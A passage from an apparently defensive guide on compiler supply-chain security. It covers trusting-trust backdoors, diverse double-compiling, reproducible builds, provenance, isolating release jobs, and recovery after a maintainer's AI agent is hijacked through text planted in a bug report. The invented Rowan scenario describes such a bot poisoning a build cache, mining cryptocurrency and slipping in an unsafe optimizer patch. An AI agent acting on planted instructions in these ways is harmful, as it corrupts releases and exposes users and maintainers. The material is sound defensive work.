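Paul Karger and Roger Schell had first published the idea about ten years earlier, in a 1974 security study of the Multics operating system, according to David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). Thompson tried it out on another group at Bell Labs. Because of a bug, his compiler grew by one byte every time the group rebuilt it. They noticed, and they experimented with it until the self-copying part broke, though Thompson is not sure they ever understood what they had been looking at. Wheeler later gave this account in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust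 through Diverse Double-Compiling*, correcting the long-held belief that the group had never noticed anything.

A hijacked agent could start such an attack by planting the backdoor in the source, waiting for one release, and then removing the backdoor in what looks like a cleanup. Wheeler mentions this route in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) as a reason why compiling everything themselves doesn't help users. An agent that can reach the machine or cache where the project keeps its existing compiler binary could also replace that binary directly, without ever changing the source.

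The attack is harder than a bad optimization, because the backdoor has to recognize the compiler's source even after developers have rewritten parts of it, or the next rebuild will remove it. Wheeler warns that an attacker can include several triggers in case one fails, and that a backdoor that misfires may look like an odd compiler bug, which people will work around without asking what caused it. Nobody appears to have reported an AI agent attempting such an attack.

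### XcodeGhost

In 2015, attackers showed that they could reach millions of people through Xcode, Apple's software for building iPhone apps, without any self-copying code. The installer was almost 3 GB, and developers in China often found it slow to download from Apple's servers. Someone posted links to copies on Baidu's file-sharing service in forums these developers used. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* reports that all the linked copies of versions 6.1 to 6.4 contained malware.

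The attackers had put a file with the same name as one of Apple's standard components, CoreServices, in a place where Xcode looks for components by default. When a developer built an app, Xcode linked the attackers' code into it. The app then sent details such as the device's name, type, language and country, and an identifier, to a server. The developer's source contained none of the attackers' code, and Apple's reviewers approved infected apps for the App Store.

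According to internal Apple emails made public during its court case with Epic Games, 128 million customers had downloaded at least one of more than 2,500 infected apps (quoted in Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack*). Apple said at the time that it had no information suggesting anyone had used the malware to do harm.

XcodeGhost corrupted the apps that developers built but did not copy itself into later versions of Xcode, which Apple builds from its own source on its own machines. Developers could remove it by installing a genuine Xcode and rebuilding their apps. Installing a genuine copy does not remove Thompson's backdoor, because the genuine compiler contains it. XcodeGhost was also easy to detect, since verifying Apple's digital signature on the installer revealed the extra files. A compiler project should therefore verify every tool its release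 machines download, including those it has used for years.

### Diverse double-compiling

Signatures can't reveal a backdoor that was in the compiler before its developers signed it. Wheeler's method for finding such a backdoor, diverse double-compiling, compares the suspect binary with one built starting from an unrelated compiler. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a few sentences in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out, proved it formally and tested it.

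Suppose someone suspects the binary of Alder's version 9. The method uses these symbols:

- *cA* is the suspect binary.
- *sA* is the source from which Alder says it built *cA*.
- *cP* is the parent, the compiler binary with which Alder says it did so. Here, that is version 8.
- *sP* is the source of the parent.
- *cT* is a trusted compiler that has nothing to do with Alder's.

Write compile(*s*, *c*) for the binary that results from compiling source *s* with compiler *c*. Alder claims that *cA* = compile(*sA*, *cP*). The test has four steps:

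1. Repeat Alder's own build, compile(*sA*, *cP*), and check that the result equals *cA*. If it doesn't, find out why before going on.
2. Compile the parent's source with the trusted compiler: *stage1* = compile(*sP*, *cT*).
3. Compile the suspect's source with the result: *stage2* = compile(*sA*, *stage1*).
4. Compare *stage2* with *cA*, bit for bit.

The check does not require two different compilers to produce the same bytes. People often object that they never do, and Wheeler complains that this misunderstanding is especially hard to shake. *stage1* and *cP* will almost certainly differ, because different compilers produced them. But both are translations of the same source, *sP*, so they should behave the same way and produce the same output when they compile *sA*. If an ancestor of *cA* had inserted a backdoor into it, *cA* would contain extra code that *stage2* lacks, because the trusted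 compiler does not insert Alder's backdoor.

The first step acts like the control in an experiment. It fails whenever a project has not recorded everything that affects its builds, and Wheeler's dissertation reports that projects often have not. A corrupted compiler can pass this step, so passing does not by itself show that the compiler is clean.

#### What the test requires

The trusted compiler must be able to compile *sP*, including any unusual language features *sP* uses. It can be slow and do no optimization, since nobody needs to use it for anything else. It can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this test.

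The compiler that *sP* describes has to be deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input, but the trusted compiler doesn't have to be.

The test requires that no one has tampered, in a way that would change the result, with the machines that run it, the tool that compares the files, or the way the tester obtained the source and the suspect binary. To pass the test, an attacker would also have to corrupt one of these or *cT*. Corrupting *cT* is difficult because the defender picks it, possibly after the attack, and can repeat the test with a different one.

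#### What a match or a mismatch proves

If the files match and the conditions hold, *cA* does what *sA* specifies. A person can then learn what the compiler does by reading its source.

Wheeler proved that an honest binary always matches when the conditions hold. If the files differ, either the binary is not honest or one of the conditions has failed, so the test doesn't establish that anyone has attacked the compiler. The cause may be a date stored in the file or a bug in the trusted compiler. If the first step succeeded and only the last one failed, an incomplete record of the build is a less likely explanation, and the tester should look at which parts of the two files differ.

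Wheeler tried the method on a small C compiler, a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted version of that Lisp compiler, and GCC. Others have applied it to the C compiler in GNU Mes, a project that aims to build a whole operating system from source. They compiled the Mes compiler on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with an unrelated compiler, tcc, and got identical binaries each time. Wheeler welcomed this but thought it raised confidence only to a limited extent, because the three distributions shared so many components.

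#### What it cannot find

Diverse double-compiling does not detect malicious code in the source. If a hijacked agent gets its patch to Alder's optimizer merged, the safety condition is missing from *sA* itself. Both ways of building the compiler then reproduce the fault and the files match, which is the correct result for this test. Wheeler says explicitly that someone still has to review both *sA* and *sP*.

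This limit matters for a project deciding whether to admit an agent. An agent that reads bug reports and writes patches works on source code, so a hijacked one is much more likely to produce a bad patch than a self-copying backdoor in a binary. A maintainer with a few days for security work should review optimizer changes and changed test results before setting up diverse double-compiling. Diverse double-compiling becomes worthwhile when an agent, or a job it can influence, has had access to the binaries the project uses to build its releases.

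The tester should also take *sA* from the repository that people review, because a release archive can contain code that the repository doesn't, as the one for XZ Utils did.

### Reproducible builds

Both comparisons in Wheeler's test need a reproducible build, which yields bit-for-bit the same binary from the same source, tools and environment. Reproducible builds can also reveal tampering without the rest of the test. If two people who share no machines build the same release, an attacker who tampers with only one of the builds will make the resulting files differ. Wheeler recommends this comparison as a defence against attacks like the one on the software company SolarWinds, where malware inserted a backdoor during the company's build.

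The second builder has to avoid the first one's build cache, or both will load the same tampered files. Their outputs will also match if both start from the same corrupted compiler binary, so reproducible builds do not protect against Thompson's backdoor.

Compilers fail to be reproducible for ordinary reasons, such as storing the date or a directory name in the output, or writing results from several threads in the order the threads finish.

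In version 9.12.1, GHC's developers (2024) introduced a flag, `-fobject-determinism`, that makes the compiler's output much more deterministic, though not completely, and slows compilation by 1% to 2%. GHC's *Version 9.12.1* release notes describe the flag as experimental. In *ghc*, a change to the Nixpkgs software collection, Engelen turned the flag on by default for Haskell packages from GHC 9.12.1 on and reported that it fixed a significant number of them.

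Developers were still finding such faults in 2026. In March they corrected one introduced when a data structure was replaced. GHC had been passing packages to the linker in an order that varied, so two builds of the same library listed its dependencies differently. GHC's *Version 9.12.4* release notes list two more corrections, one of which also appears in the *Version 9.14.2* notes. None of the three faults would have harmed a user, but anyone who rebuilds GHC to check a release has to work out whether a difference comes from one of these or from something worse. A program called diffoscope makes this easier by showing how two files differ.

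GCC's normal build compiles the compiler three times, using the previous binary for the second and third compilations, and stops if the last two binaries differ. In symbols, if *s* is GCC's source and *m* is the compiler the developer starts with, the build produces *m0* = compile(*s*, *m*), *m1* = compile(*s*, *m0*) and *m2* = compile(*s*, *m1*), and checks that *m1* = *m2*. This check catches many accidental faults, including most cases where the compiler's output varies between runs. It doesn't detect a careful version of Thompson's backdoor, because *m1* and *m2* would both contain the backdoor and still match. Thompson's own version would have failed the check because it added a byte to the compiler with each compilation.

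Rust's compiler, rustc, has a similar repeated build, and its developers treat unexplained differences between builds that should be identical as bugs. This policy doesn't guarantee that any given release is reproducible, so a maintainer who relies on a specific version of rustc or GHC should build it twice, on different machines and in different directories, and compare the results.

### Bootstrapping

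Bootstrapping means building a compiler with an earlier binary of itself or with another compiler. Each of those compilers was also built with a compiler, and the chain begins with one that nobody can check. Some developers try to shrink the unchecked part of the chain, ideally to a program small enough for a person to read its machine code.

Efforts to reduce the prebuilt binaries needed to build a compiler have come furthest with GCC. A participant in NixOS's *Nixpkgs Stdenv* chat room (2026) said in January that the standard build environment of Nixpkgs, which on Linux includes GCC, now needs only four things that aren't source code: an x86-compatible computer with its firmware, a running Linux kernel, the Nix build tool, and a tiny starting program called the stage0 seed. The participant added that another project, live-bootstrap, could replace the prebuilt kernel and the build tool.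 A chat message is weak evidence, but it fits what Wheeler reports about GNU Mes, which has repeatedly halved the amount of unreadable binary code that the Guix operating system starts from.

Such chains need constant upkeep because they include very old software. In GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2024), users complained that an old version of GCC no longer built and that an old version of the OpenSSL library failed its tests because the test certificates had expired.

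mrustc, an alternative Rust compiler written in C++, can build certain older versions of rustc. From there, each version can build the next, up to the current one. The official build instead downloads a recent rustc binary. mrustc is also a candidate for *cT*, at least for the versions it can compile. Manish Goregaokar has demonstrated Thompson's attack in Rust, so the danger is not limited to C.

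GHC is the hardest of the three. As Breitner writes in *More thoughts on a bootstrappable GHC*, "In order to build GHC, you need GHC." The most promising attempt to get around this dates from 2017. *Bootstrapping Haskell*, a first-hand account from that year, explains why the obvious candidates failed. Hugs, an older Haskell system written in C, can't handle modules that refer to each other in a circle, which even the earliest versions of GHC contain. Another compiler, nhc98, is itself written in Haskell. Its release includes C files from which one can build it, but another program generated those files, and *Bootstrapping Haskell* calls relying on them almost as bad as relying on a stranger's binary. nhc98 also works only on 32-bit machines.

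A newer candidate is MicroHs, a small Haskell compiler. According to a participant in the forum discussion *What's needed to bootstrap GHC with hugs?*, it needs only a C compiler and an included file of combinators. A Haskell compiler generated that file too, so the objection to nhc98's C files also applies here. The participant suggested finding the latest version of GHC that MicroHs can compile and that can in turn compile MicroHs. A tester could then check that version with a method like Wheeler's and use it to build later ones. Nobody appears to have done this all the way to a current GHC.

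For now, a maintainer can't properly apply diverse double-compiling to a current GHC, because no independent compiler can serve as *cT*. Using an old GHC binary from a different distributor would reveal a backdoor added recently to one line of binaries, but not one in a common ancestor. GHC therefore depends more than GCC does on keeping its existing binaries safe, which is a strong reason to keep an agent away from the machines that hold them.

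### Signatures and provenance

A digital signature on a release proves that someone with the project's signing key approved exactly these bytes, but it doesn't show how they were produced. Provenance is a signed record of the source and build process that produced a file. It lets users check, for example, that Alder's release job built the file from a particular commit on the main branch.

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation that grades such records. It has three levels for builds, above a level 0 that requires nothing:

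- **Level 1:** the build produces a provenance record. Anyone could still forge it.
- **Level 2:** a hosted build platform creates and signs the record, so a developer can't simply write one on a laptop.
- **Level 3:** the platform also prevents builds from influencing each other and keeps the signing key away from the steps that the project itself defines.

A project that admits an agent should aim for level 3, which requires that builds can't influence each other and explicitly includes the build cache in that requirement. At level 2, a release job can load files that an agent's job has tampered with and still receive an authentic record. If a project runs its own server, as GHC does with GitLab, the record is also only as reliable as that server and its administrators.

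Provenance cannot show that the source is harmless. If Alder's maintainers merge an agent's malicious patch, the record will still correctly identify the commit that contains it and the job that built it. Version 1.2 of SLSA added separate levels for how a project controls its source, and the highest requires two trusted people to agree to each change. Alder doesn't count an agent as one of the two. This rule makes a bad patch less likely to be merged, but the record can't show whether either person read the patch carefully.

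Users should also check that a record names the expected job and branch, as well as the repository. On a platform such as GitHub, an agent's job runs in the project's repository too, so it may be able to obtain a valid record for something it has built. A check that accepts any record from Alder's repository would accept that one. A maintainer can test the check by building a harmless file in an ordinary job, obtaining a record for it, and trying to install it as a release. The installer should reject that file, and should also reject a genuine release after someone has changed one byte.

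### Keeping release jobs apart

A release job must not share a runner, build cache or token with any job that an agent can influence, including the ordinary test jobs that run the agent's unreviewed patches.

If a release job runs on a machine that a test job used earlier, the test job may have replaced a library or the compiler binary itself. For most projects, that would compromise one release. In a compiler project, that release may be used to build the next one, so if the replacement contained a backdoor that copied itself into each compiler it built, every later release would have the backdoor too.

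A shared cache has the same effect even when jobs run on separate machines, and it was probably the route from Cline's issue-sorting job to its publishing tokens. Giving the agent read-only access to the cache is not enough if the jobs that test its patches can write to it. Alder's release job uses no cache. If this makes the build take four hours instead of one, a monthly release adds only three hours of build time a month. Alder's nightly builds use a separate cache that only they can write to.

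Alder's publishing token exists only in the release job, expires when the job ends, and does not work for anything else. Nightly builds use a different token, which can't publish under the regular release name.

To release version 9 of Alder, a maintainer first picks a commit. A fresh machine fetches the source, the packages and the version 8 binary, and checks each against a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) listed in the repository. It then builds version 9 without a cache. A second maintainer does the same on a machine at a different company. If the two builds are identical, a separate job signs and publishes one of them. That job runs none of the project's code, so malicious code in the compiler or its tests never runs where the signing key is.

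The list of hashes needs special protection. An attacker could replace the compiler that builds every future release by changing only one line of the list, and a hurried reviewer might not notice that one random-looking string had replaced another. Alder's agents are not allowed to edit the list. When a maintainer changes it, a second maintainer independently downloads the new binary and recomputes the hash.

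The people who build releases also have to own the release scripts, because an agent that can edit the release job's definition could reconnect the cache. Alder therefore treats those files like the list of hashes. The harmless-file test for disposable runners works here too, if the agent's job also leaves the file in every cache it can reach and the maintainer searches the release machine for it.

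The table compares the checks against each attack. "Original tests" are the main branch's tests with their stored results, and an "independent rebuild" is a second build on a separate machine with no shared cache.

| Attack | Source review | Original tests | Independent rebuild | Diverse double-compiling | Provenance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the source | Perhaps, if the reviewer knows that part of the compiler | Only if a test covers the fault | No, both builds contain it | No, the binary matches the bad source | No, the record is truthful |
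| Expected test result changed to hide a fault | Yes, if the reviewer questions the change | Yes | No | No | No |
| Poisoned build cache | No | Only if the tampering changes a tested result | Yes | Yes | No, though level 3 should prevent the attack |
| Binary altered after the build | No | No, they ran earlier | Yes | Yes | Yes, the file no longer fits its record |
| Self-copying backdoor in the compiler that builds the release | No | Unlikely | No, if both builds start from the same binary | Yes, if an independent compiler exists | No |
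| Stolen release token | No | No | Yes, if someone compares the published file | Yes, if someone tests the published file | Yes, if the installer insists on a record from the release job |

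## Recovering after an agent has been hijacked

When one of these checks fails or an alarm goes off on a runner, the maintainers rarely know how long an attacker has controlled the agent or what else the agent did in that time. They have to stop the damage before they investigate it. The order of these steps matters because a hasty clean-up can destroy evidence or give the attacker new credentials.

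### The order of work

1. Disable whatever starts the agent, then cancel its running and scheduled jobs. Blocking its account may not be enough, as GitLab found with cryptominers in 2021. If a suspect runner is still up, cut its network connection and copy its disk before shutting it down, because deleting a disposable machine deletes the evidence on it.
2. Copy the logs to a place where no account on the platform can delete them. They include the CI logs, the platform's record of account activity, the network records, and the agent's prompts and tool calls. The later steps depend on these logs to establish how far back to go.
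3. Revoke every token that the agent's jobs could read, whether or not the agent seems to have used it. Don't install new ones yet, since the attacker could steal them from a machine they still control.
4. Rebuild self-hosted runners from an image older than the intrusion.
5. Save a copy of the build caches and artifacts (files that CI jobs store for people or for later jobs) for the investigation, then delete them from the platform. Now it is safe to issue new tokens.
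6. List everything the agent's account changed, in every repository it could reach. The list should cover commits, branches, release tags, comments and approvals, as well as settings, access keys and scheduled jobs.
7. Review those changes again as if a stranger had sent them. The second reviewer should not be the person who approved the change the first time.
8. Rebuild the compiler, starting from a binary older than the intrusion.
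9. Tell users what happened and what to do. A short warning should go out as soon as the maintainers suspect a published build, even if they have only reached step 3.

### What mining and tampering each require

After cryptomining, the first five steps are most of the recovery work, and all that remains is to pay the compute bill. Alder's limits cap the loss at $9 a day, so ten days of mining would cost at most $90.

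The maintainers can stop there only if they can show that the agent did nothing but mine. They need evidence that its job held no token with write access, that it could not write to a cache used by other jobs, and that nothing on its machine survived after the job ended. If any of this is in doubt, they should continue as if the agent had tampered with the compiler.

After tampering, the maintainers need to find the earliest time the attacker could have acted, which is usually when the agent first read the planted text. That time determines which compiler binary is safe to start from and which changes need another review. The maintainers also need the date of the first bad commit to identify the releases that certainly contain malicious source code. They should take both dates from the platform's record of events, because the author of a commit can give it any date.

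Git can list every release tag whose history includes a particular commit, but that list omits builds that an attacker altered without touching the source. A build is suspect if any of these is true:

- Its source contains a bad commit.
- Its job loaded a package, a cache entry or another file that the agent could have changed.
- A suspect build of the compiler compiled it.

Because of the last condition, maintainers have to trace the chain through every later release, even if they have already removed the bad commit.

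### Attackers who delete their traces

Three break-ins in 2026 show what can go wrong in a clean-up. In two, the attackers used stolen GitHub credentials, and in the third they altered CI components that other projects relied on. None is known to have begun with a hijacked agent, but a hijacked agent also works through an account that the platform trusts, so its victims face many of the same problems.

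In the first, the November wfx-loot campaign, attackers deleted the jobs they had used to steal secrets, often leaving only a gap in the list of runs. According to StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom*, a gap just after a suspicious commit means the attackers' program probably ran, and maintainers should treat every secret and cloud account it could reach as stolen.

Maintainers have to copy logs off the platform while jobs are running, because it is too late to start after discovering such an attack. Other records may survive if the attacker can't reach them. The Gheist attackers also deleted their runs, within seconds according to *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026). But Help Net Security reported that GitHub's audit log, a separate record of activity in an organization, still listed the runs and their deletion. Amazon's cloud logs showed that the jobs had also signed in to the victims' cloud accounts.

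Recovery takes more than searching for known signs of an attack. On 12 November, two days into the campaign, new copies of the wfx-loot program began sending stolen data to a Telegram chat instead of the attackers' servers, so blocking the published server addresses no longer helped. StepSecurity also found the program pasted into ordinary scripts that CI already ran, including one in a test directory. A search limited to CI configuration files would have missed those copies.

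The wfx-loot program also forged passing status checks, the marks on a commit that show its tests have succeeded, to get past rules that protect important branches. Maintainers reviewing the agent's changes should therefore ignore the existing marks and rerun the tests, using the tests and expected results from before the intrusion.

### Access that survives new tokens

Some victims of wfx-loot could replace every token and the intruder could still have access. According to Help Net Security, which reported findings by the security company Aikido, the program created new long-lived keys for Amazon's cloud. It also let any Amazon cloud account use one of the victim's roles there. On Microsoft's Azure, it registered the compromised repository as a trusted source of sign-ins, which lets CI jobs in that repository sign in without a stored password or token.

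The last two changes affect permissions, not secrets, so a maintainer who works through a list of tokens will miss them. A compiler project that rents its runners or stores its releases in a cloud should compare its current cloud permissions with a copy saved before the intrusion. It should do the same on its code platform, where an attacker could have invited a new member, added a key that can push code, or registered their own runner.

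One account can also expose many projects. Aikido counted 10,431 of the campaign's test pull requests in repositories that the compromised account didn't own but had access to. If a project has lent its agent's account to a sister project, the maintainers of both have to clean up.

### The token Cline failed to revoke

When Cline's developers tried to revoke the exposed npm token, they deleted the wrong one. They then checked npm's page of tokens for their organization, which showed none active, but Rizwan later explained that this page did not list the exposed token.

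Khan told Cline that his anonymous correspondent claimed to have working credentials. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked all its earlier publishing tokens. It had also audited its releases up to 9 February and found nothing wrong. After the unauthorized release on 17 February, Cline told Khan that it should have investigated his warnings more carefully.

Cline now requires its developers to test the old credential or compare its fingerprint, a short string that identifies it, with that of the token they deleted. To test a token, a maintainer uses it before revoking it to make a harmless request that requires it, such as asking which account it belongs to. After the token is revoked, the same request should fail. If a project no longer has a copy of the token, or can't tell which one leaked, it can revoke every token that could have been exposed. It can also ask the package registry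 for help. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) describes how the Python registry invalidated tokens exposed in an earlier campaign and emailed the maintainers.

Cline's second audit, which ran to 17 February, is a better model for checking npm packages than for checking editor extensions. For npm, its developers downloaded every package published in the original exposure window, which opened on 21 December 2025, and compared it file by file with the source code. For the editor extension, Rizwan describes matching each version to a tag in the repository and an authorized release job. This would expose a version that a thief had published from their own computer, but not one altered through the build cache, because that alteration would happen inside an authorized job. A compiler project should compare the contents of its releases, ideally with a fresh build.

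### Clean-ups that nobody finished

Many projects don't remove malicious code even after somebody has publicly reported it. In September 2025, GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, discovered an earlier wave of the October 2026 GhostAction campaign. By 5 October 2026, the owners of only 124 of 772 affected repositories (16%) had cleaned them, according to GitGuardian's figures in ENTER.CO's *Hackers robaron accesos de GitHub y apuntaron a claves de OpenAI*. In 92 cases, the attackers reused a job left over from 2025 and pointed it to a new server.

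Files left behind by one attacker can also help others. In more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attackers put their program into files left by GhostAction, although Aikido thinks different people were probably behind the two campaigns. GitGuardian warns that several groups share the same stolen GitHub credentials. A victim who replaces only the leaked secrets, and not the credential that let the attacker in, can expect another attack.

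The planted text could hijack the agent again when the maintainers turn it back on, if the settings that let the agent act on the text are still in place. The maintainers should save the text as evidence and then remove it from the tracker, including from closed issues, comments and stored test cases. Any text left there could also hijack a contributor's own agent, even while the maintainers' agent is off.

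Maintainers can decide what to revoke first by checking which secrets the malicious job was written to steal. In the 2025 wave, GitGuardian found similar jobs that listed different secrets. The list may be incomplete, though. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* reports that the October version also searched the whole Git history for keys. Git keeps old versions of every file, so a key committed by accident and later deleted is still there, and it still works if nobody has revoked it.

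The third case involves two components from a group called actions-cool. Other projects use them in CI to manage issues and comments, and projects usually refer to such components by a version tag. In May 2026 attackers moved both components' tags to malicious code that stole credentials, and GitHub disabled the repositories. The Hacker News reported that jobs that named an exact good commit instead of a tag were unaffected.

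On 16 September the repositories came back online with the malicious code still in place, according to SC Media's *Compromised GitHub Actions re-enabled, posing supply chain risks*. Any job that used the tags would have run that code the next time it started, without anyone changing the job. Many such jobs run daily or whenever someone opens an issue, so they probably ran the code within a day. GitHub then disabled the repositories again.

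Projects that had relied on the block in May were exposed again in September, but those that had removed the components or pinned a good commit were not. Switching off a hijacked agent leaves a similar risk, because its malicious branches, cached files and scheduled jobs are harmless only while they stay inactive. Maintainers need to remove them before restarting anything.

### Ten days at an invented project

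Rowan is another invented compiler project, with looser settings than Alder's. Its repair bot reads bug reports, has a shell, and shares a build cache with the job that makes nightly compilers. That job runs only when a maintainer wants a build to test.

On day 0, a stranger hijacks the bot through a bug report, and the bot puts a doctored package in the cache. On day 2, the nightly job loads the package and publishes a compiler. On day 4, a maintainer merges the bot's patch loosening a safety condition in the optimizer. On day 7, Rowan releases version 3.2. The release job doesn't use the cache, but it compiles 3.2 with the nightly compiler from day 2, because the source now uses a feature that version 3.1 lacks.

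On day 10, a maintainer notices that one of the bot's jobs has kept a processor busy for five hours without writing a file, and finds a cryptominer. She checks what else the bot could do, rather than just stopping the job and paying for the five hours. She finds that it had write access to the cache and that the project has merged several of its patches since the miner's instructions first appeared in the tracker.

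Within an hour, the maintainers disable the bot, disconnect its runner and copy the logs. They revoke the tokens that afternoon and check that each one has stopped working. They also take down the nightly build and version 3.2 and post a brief warning, although they haven't yet found anything wrong with either release.

The bot's saved prompts show that it first obeyed the stranger on day 0. The maintainers use this date to sort the builds:

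| Build | Source contains the bad patch? | Loaded the doctored package? | Compiled by | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, a month before day 0 | No | No | 3.0 | Trust it and rebuild from it |
| Nightly, day 2 | No | Yes | 3.1 | Withdraw it |
| 3.2, day 7 | Yes | No | The nightly from day 2 | Withdraw it and publish 3.2.1 |

The maintainers start from 3.1, because if they only removed the patch and built again, they would be using the doctored nightly compiler to build the repaired version. One of them downloaded a copy of 3.1 before day 0, and they check it against the hash published at the time. They then use it to compile the nightly's source on a rebuilt machine with an empty cache. If Rowan's builds are reproducible, comparing the result with the published nightly also shows whether the doctored package changed the compiler.

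The bot had six patches merged in those ten days. The maintainers revert all six, because this is quicker than deciding which ones to trust, and restore the good ones after a second review. They compile the resulting source with their clean nightly compiler and release it as version 3.2.1 instead of reusing 3.2, so that users don't have two different files with the same name. If they had also doubted 3.1, they would have needed to rebuild it through a second, independent compiler.

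Rowan's notice to users can follow Cline's advisory in OSV, a public vulnerability database. The advisory lists the affected version, what had changed in it, the relevant times, and the number of the corrected version. Updating Cline didn't remove OpenClaw, so users also had to uninstall it themselves. Similarly, installing Rowan 3.2.1 repairs the compiler but not the programs users have already built. The notice therefore tells them to recompile everything they built with version 3.2 or the nightly, and to warn anyone they gave those programs to.

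The developers who tested the bot's patches need a separate message, because they ran its code on the computers where they keep their credentials for pushing changes to Rowan. They have to replace those credentials and check their machines before anyone turns the bot back on.
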